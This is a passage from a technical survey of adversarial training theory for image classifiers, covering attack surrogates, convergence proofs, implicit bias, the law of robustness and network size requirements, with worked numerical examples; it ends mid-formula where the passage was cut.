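In the standard formulation, the attacker maximises the same surrogate loss that the defender minimises. This is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argued in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the attacker should instead aim directly for misclassification.

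Their argument rests on examples like this one, with four classes of which the first is correct. One perturbation makes the network output the probabilities (0.49, 0.51, 0, 0), and another makes it output (0.26, 0.24, 0.25, 0.25). Only the first causes a mistake, but the cross-entropy is 0.71 for the first and 1.35 for the second, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses the harmless perturbation.

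The problem arises only with three or more classes. With two, cross-entropy rises as the probability of the correct class falls, and the network errs once that probability drops below one half. With ten classes, a cross-entropy below 0.69 guarantees a correct answer and one above 2.30 guarantees a mistake, but a value in between can occur with either.

Robey and colleagues had the attacker choose the perturbation and the wrong class that maximise the wrong class's score minus the correct class's score. They proved that if this maximum is positive, the perturbation is an adversarial example, and that otherwise none exists. The defender still minimises the cross-entropy, so the two players have different objectives and the game is no longer zero-sum.

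The resulting attack, BETA (best targeted attack), runs one search per wrong class and keeps the most successful result. Each CIFAR-10 image has nine wrong classes, so a ten-step attack takes 90 gradient computations, compared with ten for PGD. When used only as an attack, BETA matched AutoAttack on robust CIFAR-10 classifiers.

Cevher reports the results of training with it. The table shows each method's lowest accuracy under any of five attacks, for both the best network saved during training and the last one.

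| Training method | Clean accuracy, last | Lowest robust accuracy, best | Lowest robust accuracy, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.2% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 86.7% | 41.4% | 41.0% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.3% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 81.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

At its best, the ten-step BETA network is less than a point more robust than the PGD network. The difference is larger at the end of training, when the PGD network has lost about four points and the BETA networks have lost almost nothing. Robey and colleagues concluded that robust overfitting results from using the wrong surrogate for the attacker, although other explanations exist.

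They also wrote that the surrogate "voids all guarantees" on robustness, which goes too far. Frank's bound shows that a low robust loss guarantees a low robust error, and it also holds for cross-entropy with several classes, provided the attacker finds the true maximum. The objection matters when the loss remains high, as it does for hard images. Training then spends effort on inputs that the network already classifies correctly and neglects others that it gets wrong.

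### Convergence in very wide networks

The first convergence theorems for neural networks rely on the lazy regime, not on each training step lowering the robust loss. In this regime, the weights of a very wide network barely move, so its output is almost linear in them. For any fixed attacked inputs, the loss is then almost convex in the weights.

Let Lₜ be the loss on the attacked inputs of step t. Each step has its own loss function because the attacker responds to the current weights θₜ. Online learning, the theory of decisions made against a changing sequence of losses, provides a bound for this situation. If the losses are convex, G is the largest gradient length and the learning rate is chosen suitably, then for any fixed weights u at distance R from the starting point, after T steps,

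average of Lₜ(θₜ) ≤ average of Lₜ(u) + RG/√T

No attack can raise the loss of u above its robust loss, so the right side is at most the robust loss of u plus RG/√T. With R = 10, G = 1 and T = 10,000 steps, RG/√T is 0.1. If the attacker always finds the worst perturbation, the left side is the average robust loss during training. Some network during training must then have a robust loss at most 0.1 above that of u, even if some steps raised the robust loss.

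The remaining step is to prove that some u close to the starting point has a low robust loss. Gao and colleagues (2019) proved this for training inputs whose perturbation sets are separated, using the fact that the linear approximation of a very wide network can represent very general functions. Their convergence argument covers deep networks with smooth activations. It holds for any attack used in training but bounds the loss only under that attack. For the robust loss to approach zero, however, their theory requires a width and running time that grow exponentially with the input dimension, and an activation function that practitioners do not use.

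Zhang and colleagues (2020) removed the exponential dependence on dimension for networks with one hidden layer and ReLU activations. Their inputs have length 1, as do the attacked versions, and any two training inputs are at least a distance Δ apart, with Δ greater than 2ε. They proved that adversarial training reaches a robust training loss of at most α if the width is a polynomial in d and in (n/α)^(1/γ), where

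γ = Δ(Δ − 2ε)

The quantity γ measures how easily a network can tell the perturbation sets apart. An attacked version of xᵢ has an inner product with xᵢ of at least 1 − ε²/2, while an attacked version of any other training input has one of at most 1 − (Δ − ε)²/2. These bounds differ by γ/2. A function of the inner product that jumps from 0 to 1 between them can pick out the neighbourhood of xᵢ, and adding up n such functions, each multiplied by its label, fits the whole training set robustly. The main step in the proof is to show that a ReLU network with weights close to their random starting values can approximate such a jump.

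The bound is polynomial only when the separation is fixed. With Δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, γ is 0.8 and the exponent 1/γ is 1.25. With Δ = 0.3 and the same ε, γ is 0.03 and the exponent is about 33. For 50,000 examples and α = 0.01, the factor (n/α)^(1/γ) then exceeds 10²⁰⁰. The theorem shows that high dimension alone does not prevent convergence, but it requires widths far beyond those of real networks.

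Both results concern the training loss. Showing that it is small under every allowed attack also requires assuming that the attacker finds the worst perturbation.

### Any width, on separable data

A 2023 analysis of networks with one hidden layer accounts for the attacker's search and does not assume the lazy regime. It holds for any width and any starting weights. It assumes a leaky ReLU activation, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs where the ordinary ReLU is flat, and linearly separable data with a margin that survives the attack.

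Separability makes a guarantee at any width plausible. Suppose a unit vector v classifies every training input correctly with a margin greater than ε in the attacker's norm, so every attacked input stays on the correct side. The leaky ReLU has a positive slope everywhere, so every hidden unit receives a gradient from every attacked input. Whichever attacked inputs the attacker returns, each update moves the unit's weights further along v or −v, depending on whether the unit's output counts towards the positive or the negative class. With the ordinary ReLU, a unit that is inactive on all the data would receive no gradient and never move.

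To bound the number of PGD steps, the analysis changes the attacker's loss. Let t be the network's score multiplied by the true label, so that the network is correct when t is positive. The logistic loss log(1 + e^(−t)) has a slope of size 1/(1 + e^t), which is about 0.00005 at t = 10. PGD therefore barely moves when the network is confident and correct, although using only the sign of the gradient avoids most of this problem in practice. The analysis reflects the loss about the origin to get −log(1 + e^t), whose slope at t = 10 is almost 1 in size. Both losses are largest where t is smallest, so the worst input stays the same. The reflected loss is always below the count of errors, so here too the attacker maximises a lower bound on the error while the defender minimises an upper bound.

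The theorem gives explicit numbers of steps for both the attacker and the trainer, and it bounds the robust error on new data as well as on the training set. However, it assumes data for which a linear classifier could solve the same problem, and for linear classifiers the worst perturbation has an exact formula. The result shows that a network's nonlinearity does not prevent adversarial training from working on easy data, but it does not explain how networks fit attacked photographs.

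### Small attacks in the lazy regime

Wang and colleagues proved in 2022 that the lazy regime makes robustness difficult. For networks with one hidden layer and inputs of length 1, a single gradient step on the input, with a length of order 1/√d, is enough to change the network's answer, even when the network generalises well on clean data.

The cause is the random function that the network computes before training. Take a network of width m,

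f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ · max(0, wᵣ · x)

where each aᵣ is +1 or −1 at random and each wᵣ has independent standard Gaussian entries. For an input of length 1, the output typically has a size of about 0.7, while its gradient with respect to the input has a length of about √(d/2). With the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, the gradient is about 39 long, so a step of length 0.018 is enough to bring a typical output to zero. An image whose pixels have a root-mean-square value of 0.5 on a 0–1 scale has a length of about 28, and the equivalent step for it has a length of 0.5. A maximum-norm attacker with ε = 8/255 can make a change more than three times as long.

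Lazy training does little to remove this sensitivity. Suppose training moves each wᵣ by at most C/√m. The output at any input of length 1 then changes by at most C, which is enough to fit the labels if C is somewhat above 1. But the input gradient starts with length √(d/2), and the m small weight changes together alter it only by order C, so its length stays roughly the same. An attack of length about C/√d therefore still succeeds. This holds for any training method that keeps the weights this close to their starting values, including adversarial training.

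The theorems of Gao and Zhang are consistent with this because they do not hold C fixed. C has to grow at least in proportion to √d for the network to withstand perturbations of a fixed radius ε. In Zhang and colleagues' proof, the distance the weights may move is polynomial in (n/α)^(1/γ), and the network's enormous width keeps the change in each weight small. In a network of practical width, the weights would have to move much further relative to their starting size, and the linear approximation behind these convergence proofs would break down.

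## Optimisation view: which solution gradient descent selects

If a linear classifier gets every attacked training point right, scaling up its weights increases every margin and moves the robust logistic loss closer to zero without reaching it. No finite weights therefore minimise the loss, and many directions of w drive it to zero as the weights grow. The training algorithm determines which direction w takes. This preference for one solution among many that fit the data equally well is called the algorithm's implicit bias.

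For ordinary training, Soudry and colleagues showed in 2018 that the weights grow without limit under gradient descent, but their direction converges to the maximum-margin direction, whose boundary lies as far as possible, in Euclidean distance, from the nearest training point. The logistic loss has an exponential tail, so once the weights are large, the points nearest the boundary contribute almost all of the gradient.

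### The direction of largest robust margin

Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, proved the counterpart for adversarial training. For a weight vector w of Euclidean length 1, the robust margin is

min over i of yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − ε‖w‖\*

If some linear classifier is correct on every attacked training point, gradient descent with small steps converges to the direction with the largest margin on those points. At larger attack radii, where no linear classifier is, the robust loss has a single finite minimiser.

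Against an ℓ2 attacker, ‖w‖\* is 1 for every candidate, so the attack lowers every margin by ε and adversarial training ends in the same direction as ordinary training. Against a maximum-norm attacker, the margin falls by ε‖w‖₁, which varies between candidates, so adversarial and ordinary training can end in different directions.

Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, give an example with two training points, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both labelled +1, and an attacker with a maximum-norm radius of 1/4. Without the attacker, the best direction is (2, 1), towards the first point, which is nearer the origin. With the attacker, a vector (w₁, w₂) with positive entries has a margin of w₁/4 on the first point and (w₁ + w₂)/4 on the second. The first margin is smaller, and it does not depend on w₂ because the attacker can erase the point's entire second coordinate.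 The best unit vector is therefore (1, 0).

| Direction | Margin without attack | Robust margin at ε = 1/4 | Largest radius withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), from ordinary training | 0.559 | 0.224 | 0.417 |
| (1, 0), from adversarial training | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

### How slowly the direction settles

Both weights grow in this example, and w₂ vanishes only relative to w₁. The attacker turns the two points into (1/4, 0) and (1/4, 1/4), so the first pushes only on w₁, while the second pushes on both weights equally. As w₂ grows, the second point has a larger margin than the first, and its push shrinks by a factor of e^(−w₂/4) relative to the first's. For large t, w₁ grows like 4 ln t and w₂ like 4 ln ln t. With a learning rate of 1, w₂ is still about a fifth of w₁ after a million steps and an eighth after a trillion.

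Feng and Paudice proved that the distance from the limiting direction shrinks at least as fast as ln ln t / ln t, up to a constant, on every dataset that a linear classifier can separate under attack. The example attains this rate, so no faster rate holds in general. Their theorem allows any constant learning rate. Li and colleagues had proved the weaker rate 1/√(ln t), and for the maximum norm they needed learning rates that shrink exponentially with √d, where d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and e^(−√d) is about 10⁻²⁴.

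Adversarial training with ℓ2 perturbations can converge to the maximum-margin direction faster than ordinary training. Let γ be the largest margin that any unit vector achieves, and let ε be the attack radius. Li and colleagues showed that after t steps the norm of the weights is at least of order ln t/(γ − ε), up to lower-order terms, because a smaller robust margin γ − ε requires larger weights to reach the same loss. The component of the weights orthogonal to the maximum-margin direction stays bounded, so the error in direction shrinks as the weights grow. If ε is set just below γ, at a distance that depends on the planned number of steps T, the error falls like 1/√T up to logarithmic factors, compared with 1/log T for ordinary training. With every constant set to 1 and logarithmic factors ignored, reaching an error of 0.05 takes about 500 million steps of ordinary training and 400 of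 adversarial training.

That speed-up requires knowing γ almost exactly, which is hard in practice. Li and colleagues nevertheless saw a similar speed-up in networks with one hidden layer trained to distinguish handwritten 2s from 9s. Adversarial training lowered the loss on clean training digits faster than ordinary training, though the advantage shrank in wider networks. They suggested that wider networks have larger margins and so need a larger radius.

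Convergence can also be slow in nonlinear models. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied ordinary training of a network with two ReLU neurons on two points of a line, −1 and +1, with opposite labels. The most robust boundary is at 0, and gradient descent converges to it. But the boundary's position is a ratio whose numerator approaches a constant set by the initial weights and whose denominator grows like ln t, so for almost every starting point its distance from 0 shrinks only like 1/ln t. Training runs of realistic length may therefore stop well short of the solutions that these theorems describe.

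### Large steps and a loss that keeps rising

Practitioners use much larger learning rates than the early theorems allowed, and in ordinary logistic regression large rates help. Wu and colleagues proved in 2024 that the loss may fluctuate at first but after some point never rises again. With a learning rate proportional to the number of steps T, the final loss is of order 1/T², up to logarithmic factors.

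Neither property carries over to maximum-norm adversarial training. For every radius ε below 2 and every T above 64/ε, Feng and Paudice construct a dataset on which the robust loss after T steps is still above a positive constant that depends only on ε, whatever the learning rate. The dataset is a single example whose first entry is 2 and whose other 16T⁴ entries are each 1/(4T²). The attacker can erase the small entries because they are below ε, so the most robust classifier uses only the first entry.

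Let T = 100 and ε = 1, with a learning rate r. The weights start at zero, where the attacker gains nothing, so the first update follows the clean example. It raises the first weight by r and each of the 1.6 billion small weights by r/80,000, which adds up to 20,000r across the small weights. The attacker can exploit all of them at once, so the robust margin falls to about −20,000r, despite a gain of 2r from the first entry. Later updates push the small weights below zero, and they keep oscillating around it. A learning rate small enough to make these oscillations harmless moves the first weight too little in 100 steps.

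For any fixed dataset that a linear classifier can separate under attack, the robust loss falls to zero roughly like 1/t, but this guarantee is not uniform over all such datasets. Feng and Paudice also proved that on the one-example dataset the loss rises at infinitely many steps, despite its long-run downward trend. The rises occur because steps of fixed size keep crossing the kink in ‖w‖₁ at zero. An example whose dimension grows like T⁴ is an extreme case, and the theorem does not estimate how often such rises would occur with real images.

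### Sharpness in neural networks

For networks, Feng and Paudice ran experiments on sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction of weight space. With learning rate r, a gradient step along a direction with curvature h multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − rh, so the steps overshoot by growing amounts once h exceeds 2/r, which is 400 at a learning rate of 0.005. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that in ordinary full-batch training, sharpness climbs to about 2/r and then hovers there, a behaviour known as the edge of stability.

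Feng and Paudice trained four kinds of network, including a convolutional network and a vision transformer, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes. Under adversarial training, sharpness also rose at first, then oscillated with a downward trend and ended well below 2/r. The robust loss began to oscillate at about the same time but kept falling overall. The pattern appeared with single-step and PGD attacks, with maximum-norm and ℓ2 limits, and on a second dataset of house numbers. When they replaced the attacks with small random perturbations of the loss, sharpness behaved as in ordinary training, so step-to-step changes in the loss alone do not explain the decline. The maximum-norm radii were 2 to 4 on the 0–255 scale, below the usual 8, and each run used the whole training set at every step.

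They also proved a version of the effect in a model with two weights, u and v, whose loss depends on the product uv. Without an attacker, every point with uv = 0 is a minimum, and training from a suitable start ends at one where the sharpness is just under 2/r. If an attacker can shift u by up to ε, the worst-case loss depends on (|u| + ε)|v|, so the only minima are the points with v = 0, where the sharpness is (|u| + ε)². Training ends with u close to zero, so the final sharpness is of order r + ε². With r = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the final sharpness is on the order of 0.02, compared with 200 for ordinary training.

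Feng and Paudice do not establish what causes the decline in real networks. Their sharpness measure holds the attacked inputs fixed, so it misses any kinks in the loss that arise when the worst-case input changes. The loss may therefore oscillate even where the measured sharpness is far below 2/r.

### Exact dynamics with a fresh example at each step

Regression allows a more complete description. In July 2026, Sabelli published high-dimensional equations for stochastic gradient descent with a fresh Gaussian example at every step. These equations are easy to interpret for least squares under an ℓ2 attack.

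Let s be the root-mean-square error on clean inputs and let q = ‖w‖₂/s. On average, each step of adversarial training is a step of ridge regression with

effective learning rate = r(1 + 0.80εq)

effective ridge penalty = (ε² + 0.80ε/q) / (1 + 0.80εq)

where 0.80 stands for √(2/π). Both quantities change as the model learns. At ε = 0.5, a model with ‖w‖₂ = s has an effective learning rate of 1.4r and a ridge penalty of 0.46. If the error then falls to a tenth of ‖w‖₂, the effective learning rate rises to 5r and the penalty drops to 0.06. The random part of each step differs slightly from that of ridge regression, and Sabelli bounds the effect on the learning curve by a constant times ε².

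The changing learning rate makes steady progress harder to guarantee near the solution. In ordinary least squares with noiseless labels, any learning rate below a fixed threshold brings the weights steadily closer to the minimiser, where every residual is zero and the updates stop. In adversarial training, the attacker keeps the worst-case residuals above zero even at the robust minimiser, so updates on single examples keep moving the weights. Sabelli proved that the largest learning rate that still reduces the distance to the minimiser falls to zero as the weights approach it, so no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress all the way.

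The best schedule uses half of that largest rate at each step, but computing it requires knowing the minimiser. Choosing each step size to reduce the robust risk as much as possible works about as well when the features have similar variances. When the variances are very unequal, this method can take steps that are much too small, especially if most of the remaining error lies in low-variance directions. A large radius lessens the problem because the ridge penalty makes the curvature more similar across directions.

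With noiseless labels and independent features of variance 1, the limit for very small learning rates depends on ε. Training recovers the true weights exactly up to ε = 0.80 and returns zero from ε = 1.25 upwards. In between, it returns the true weights scaled down, to half their size at ε = 1. These limits assume that q converges as training continues, which Sabelli supports with simulations but does not prove.

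### When the optimiser and the attacker use different norms

Gradient descent is biased towards weights of small Euclidean norm, and other optimisers have other biases. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) considers steepest descent, a family of methods that choose, among steps of a given length, the one that lowers the loss fastest. Measuring length in the ℓ2 norm gives gradient descent. The ℓ1 norm gives coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient, and the maximum norm gives sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount.

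They proved that, with infinitesimally small steps, each method converges to the direction of largest robust margin, with the length of w now measured in the optimiser's norm. Equivalently, this direction minimises a mixture of the optimiser's norm and the dual of the attacker's norm. The dual norm has more weight as ε grows, and at the largest ε that the data allow, every method returns the same classifier. In the two-point example, coordinate descent would select (1, 0) even without an attacker.

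The preferred norm affects test performance because it controls how far robust error on the population can stray from robust error on the sample. Tsilivis and colleagues derived a bound for each norm. Suppose that the inputs have d = 10,000 entries, that four entries of each input and four of the true weights are non-zero, and that those entries have size 1. Without an attacker, the main terms of the bound are 4 for the ℓ2 norm and about 18 for ℓ1, up to a shared factor that shrinks like 1/√n. A maximum-norm attacker with ε = 0.25 adds 50 to the ℓ2 term and 1 to the ℓ1 term. The ℓ2 increase is large mostly because the attack introduces a factor of √d.

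However, the dual of the attacker's norm is not always the best choice. If every true weight matters but each input has only a few non-zero entries, the bound favours ℓ2 even under a maximum-norm attack.

In simulations with dense inputs and dense true weights, coordinate descent and gradient descent generalised about equally well without an attack. Under attack, when training examples were few, gradient descent's robust generalisation gap was more than 20 points larger than coordinate descent's. The bounds had predicted similar results for the two methods in this case, so they capture only part of the effect. With only four non-zero true weights, coordinate descent generalised better even without an attack, and its advantage grew under attack.

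### Architecture changes the preference too

The same optimiser can prefer different solutions in different architectures. The main theorem here, which Lyu and Zhu proved in 2022, concerns homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. ReLU networks without bias terms are an example. If the robust loss goes to zero under infinitesimally small steps, and if rescaling the weights leaves the attack unchanged, the weights converge in direction to a stationary point of this problem:

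minimise ‖θ‖₂² subject to a worst-case margin of at least 1 on every training example

A deep linear network, which multiplies the input by one matrix after another, is homogeneous and computes a linear function w·x. The smallest sum of squared weights that produces a given w depends only on ‖w‖₂ and increases with it, so the global solution is the same as for a plain linear classifier.

Gradient descent selects a different solution in a diagonal linear network, which sets each coefficient to wⱼ = aⱼ² − bⱼ² and trains a and b. The smallest value of aⱼ² + bⱼ² that produces wⱼ is |wⱼ|, so the smallest squared parameter norm that produces w is ‖w‖₁. Gradient descent on a and b therefore tends towards solutions with small ‖w‖₁, as coordinate descent on w does. Like coordinate descent, it also had the smaller robust generalisation gap in simulations by Tsilivis and colleagues, although the network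 and the ordinary linear model can represent the same classifiers.

The theorem guarantees only a stationary point, which may not be the global solution. Even a large margin in this sense means only that the network's output is large relative to the size of its weights, so the decision boundary may still be close to the inputs. Smorodinsky and colleagues cite two earlier papers that give settings where ordinary training ends at stationary points that are provably less robust than they could be.

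Tsilivis and colleagues tested the idea on networks by comparing gradient descent with sign descent on MNIST. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained to tell 2s from 7s, the choice made little difference without an attack. At ε = 0.2, both methods reached 100% robust accuracy on the training set, but sign descent did 4.1 points better on test digits, averaged over three runs. Gradient descent also showed robust overfitting, while sign descent did not. Because the data, architecture and training accuracy were the same, the optimiser alone accounts for the difference in test performance.

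The ranking reversed in convolutional networks trained on all ten digits, where gradient descent generalised better. Its advantage was largest with few training images and large radii. No theory yet predicts which optimiser suits a given network and attack.

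## Deep-learning view: how large a network must be

The choice of optimiser matters only if the network is large enough to represent a robust solution. Fitting n labels takes about n adjustable weights, because each label is one equation. Keeping each prediction stable throughout a perturbation set can take many more weights, so a network that easily fits CIFAR-10 may be too small to fit it robustly.

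### The law of robustness

A function's Lipschitz constant L is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the corresponding change in its input. If a network with L = 5 outputs 1 at some image, an attacker must move the image by at least 0.2 to bring the output to zero.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on L for models that fit noisy data. The noise level is the mean squared error of the best possible predictor, so a model with a clearly lower training error has partly fitted the noise. If such a model has p parameters and fits n examples in d dimensions, then up to constants and logarithmic factors

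L ≥ √(nd/p)

Fitting the data thus takes about n parameters, or about nd if L is to be of order 1. For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. With inputs scaled to length 1, the formula gives L = 55 for a model with 50,000 parameters and L = 3.7 for ResNet-18, a common convolutional network with about 11 million parameters.

The proof needs labels that contain noise, parameters of at most polynomial size in n and d, and inputs that satisfy isoperimetry. Isoperimetry means that a smooth function of a random input rarely strays far from its average:

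P( |f(x) − average of f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²))

for some constant c. High-dimensional Gaussians and the uniform distribution on a sphere satisfy it, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions. With random labels of +1 and −1, and ignoring constants, the argument runs as follows.

1. Fix one function f before drawing the data. Its values vary by only about L/√d, so it cannot equal +1 on many inputs and −1 on many others. At least one of these events has probability at most exp(−d/L²).
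2. About half the training labels require that unlikely value, so f fits all n examples with probability at most exp(−nd/L²).
3. For a class of N functions, the probability that any of them fits is at most N · exp(−nd/L²).
4. A class with p bounded parameters behaves like a finite class with log N of about p. A fit is therefore very unlikely unless p is at least nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

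The published constants are loose. Even for random labels, an exact fit and c = 1, the proof gives a lower bound on L of at most √(nd/p)/100, which is 0.55 for a CIFAR-10 model with 50,000 parameters. Any function that fits both labels, −1 and 1, on a sphere of radius 1 has L of at least 1, since the labels differ by 2 and no two points are more than 2 apart. The law therefore describes how the required size scales, but it doesn't give a usable minimum size for a particular network.

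A simple model shows that the scaling is right. Place a bump of height yᵢ and radius 1 on each training input. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are about 1.4 apart, so each bump is zero at the other training inputs, and the sum of the bumps fits every label with L of order 1. Storing the inputs and labels takes n(d + 1) numbers. But a new random input is also more than 1 away from every training input, so the model outputs zero there and does not generalise.

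The law also concerns only the model's steepest slope over all inputs. Bubeck and Sellke note that a model can fit the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small. A large L therefore does not imply that an attacker can succeed near a typical test image.

### How many dimensions an image really has

The figure of 154 million counts every pixel value as a separate dimension, but natural images vary in far fewer ways than that. Bubeck and Sellke hoped that the law would hold with a smaller effective dimension in place of d, and they cite estimates of slightly more than 10 for MNIST and about 40 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. If CIFAR-10 also had an effective dimension of 40, nd would be 2 million, and ResNet-18 would be more than large enough. Whether a given network is large enough under the law thus depends on the effective dimension, which is not well known.

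Bubeck and Sellke compared their theory with experiments, calling the comparison "highly speculative". In Mądry and colleagues' MNIST experiments, robust test accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. If the effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the predicted parameter count nd is between 1 and 10 million, which is closer to the observed range than the classical rule of one parameter per example. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gave 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robustly trained networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because networks were too small.

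The comparison is also weak because the experiments measured robust test accuracy under a maximum-norm attack, whereas the law concerns training error and Euclidean distance. MNIST labels contain little noise, so Bubeck and Sellke counted the hardest couple of per cent of digits as noise. The full bound includes a factor of at most σ, the square root of the noise level. If 4% of the labels were random flips, σ would be about 0.39.

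### Unbounded weights and hard labels

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured the law for networks with one hidden layer of k neurons in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (2020), where it reads L ≥ √(n/k), with no limit on the size of the weights. Bubeck and Sellke's proof does need a limit, and they built a counterexample with unbounded weights and one more layer. In it, a single unbounded parameter selects one function from an enormous list, so the number of parameters does not limit what the network can fit.

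*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, July 2026) proves the conjecture for ReLU and every other piecewise-linear activation, up to one logarithmic factor. Each ReLU neuron puts a kink in the network's output along a flat surface in input space. Kinks on different surfaces cannot cancel, because almost every point of one surface lies off all the others. The slope jumps at a kink, and a function with Lipschitz constant L cannot have a jump larger than 2L. A network with a small Lipschitz constant can therefore be rewritten with bounded weights, however large its original weights were, and the counting argument applies again. The proof counts distinct kinks, so adding redundant neurons does not get around the bound. For activations that are not piecewise linear, the conjecture remains open at most widths.

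The Lipschitz constant is also an awkward measure for classifiers, because multiplying every score by 10 makes L ten times larger without changing any label. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with class stability, the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. For a finite class of classifiers, let p be the logarithm of the number of classifiers in it. The paper proves that, in high dimension, if p is at least n and a classifier's training error is clearly below the lowest population error in the class, then its class stability is at most of order √(p/(nd)). With p = n this is 1/√d, or about 0.018 for CIFAR-10 images scaled to length 1. In the paper's experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, class stability rose with network width and tracked test accuracy, while measures based on weight norms were largely uninformative.

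However, a larger network does not guarantee a larger distance to the decision boundary. Under isoperimetry, the signed distance varies by only about 1/√d. If the inputs form a single cloud, any classifier that gives each label to a sizeable share of them therefore has a class stability of order 1/√d, whatever its size. Greater stability requires either a classifier that gives nearly all inputs the same label or data in which each class forms its own cloud.

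### Robust on the training set, robust on new data

*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) shows that a network may need to be much larger to resist attacks on new inputs than on its training examples. If the two classes are well separated relative to the attack, a ReLU network with about nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can classify all n training examples correctly under attack. Low robust error on new data can require a number of parameters exponential in d, even if a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly.

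The difficult data come from a grid with K evenly spaced values on each of the first d − 1 coordinates and the last coordinate fixed at 1/2. Each of the K^(d−1) grid points is shifted up or down by a tiny amount, and the direction, chosen arbitrarily for each point, is its label. The flat boundary at height 1/2 classifies every shifted point correctly, but an attacker can undo any shift. A robust classifier must therefore give each original grid point its arbitrarily chosen label.

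A network family that can produce all those labellings has a VC dimension of at least K^(d−1), the number of grid points. With K = 10, that is 100 when d = 3 and 10 billion when d = 11. The VC dimension of a ReLU network is at most polynomial in its number of parameters, so the number of parameters must grow exponentially with d. Li and colleagues extended the argument to networks that misclassify up to a tenth of the points.

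Li and colleagues conjectured that robust test accuracy drops because of limited expressive power, not the training algorithm. But their construction does not isolate network size as the cause. The labels on its grid follow no pattern, so a learner cannot infer a point's label without an example there, and even a network of unlimited size would need exponentially many examples. Natural image classes presumably have more regular boundaries. If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface, the required network size is exponential in k, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent, and Li and colleagues proved that this exponential dependence is unavoidable in the worst case.

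### When overfitted networks can still be robust

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, showed that smoothness can remove the exponential requirement. They assume that the probability of a positive label varies smoothly with the input, with smoothness β, and always differs from one half by more than some ζ. The classes must be at least 2ε apart in the maximum norm, and the radius must be less than a sixth of the smallest distance between training inputs. Some networks with on the order of

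n + ζ^(−d/β) · log(1/ζ)

parameters then minimise the robust training loss, which they can drive arbitrarily close to zero, and still come close to the lowest possible robust error.

Noisy labels cause the remaining excess error. A network that fits a wrong label robustly must give the wrong answer throughout a cube of half-width ε around that input. An attacker can move any input within 2ε of the cube's centre into the cube. With 100 training points in a unit square and ε = 0.01, the squares around the points cover 4% of the area, and the regions from which an attacker can reach them cover 16%. The mislabelled points account for a proportional share of each figure. Shi and colleagues proved that every network of this size that minimises the robust loss has an excess robust error of at least order n(4ε)^d, and concluded that a robust generalisation gap is inevitable.

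In high dimension that gap is negligible. At ε = 8/255 and d = 3,072, the quantity n(4ε)^d is far below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, so the mechanism cannot explain a gap of 49 points unless images occupy a tiny part of pixel space. The required network size is modest only for extremely smooth targets. With ζ = 0.1, the factor ζ^(−d/β) is 10 if β equals d, but 10^1536 if β = 2. The theorem proves only that good solutions exist. Shi and colleagues leave open whether an optimiser can find them, and their construction uses knowledge of the data distribution that a learner lacks.

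### When extra parameters hurt

The exact formula in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) suggests the opposite. The model has one hidden layer of N neurons with fixed random incoming weights, and training adjusts only the N output weights. The Gaussian inputs, noisy linear targets and ℓ2 attacker are the same as in Javanmard and colleagues' analysis of linear regression. N, n and d again grow in proportion, and the same comparison theorem yields the formula.

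The new difficulty is the nonlinearity. An attacker can change a neuron's input by at most ε, and in high dimension few neurons are close enough to their kink for this to matter much. The attack therefore acts almost linearly on the neurons that are already active. Hassani and Javanmard also proved that each neuron behaves like half of a linear measurement of the input, plus independent noise with standard deviation 0.30. Simulations with d = 100 and n = 300 matched the formula closely.

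Without an attack, the error was lowest with infinitely many neurons. Under attack, more neurons often increased the robust risk. For ε of 1 or more, the risk rose with N, peaked at some N greater than n and then fell, but never below the risk of a model that always predicts zero. An attack of this size can change the true linear function by as much as its typical value. At ε = 0.1, with 100 or 1,000 examples per input dimension, the risk in one setting rose over the whole range of N.

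The law of robustness applies only to models that fit their training data below the noise level, and adversarial training in the random-feature model does not have to do that. A small model that leaves the noise unfitted can have a small Lipschitz constant. Bubeck and Sellke recognised this exception and suggested stopping training once the error reaches the noise level. The law also gives a necessary condition on every model in a class, whereas Hassani and Javanmard computed the result of one training method, which may not find a smooth fit even if a large network contains one.

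Extra neurons can also help only a little in the random-feature model, because the target is linear and training cannot point new neurons in useful directions. An ordinary network learns its first layer, so the harm from extra neurons may not carry over to it.

### Adversarial Rademacher complexity

Counting parameters ignores the size of the weights, which may limit a large network more than its architecture does. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can match random signs. The adversarial version applies this to worst-case losses. Give each training example a random sign sᵢ and take

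average over signs of: max over f of (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ · (worst loss of f in B(xᵢ))

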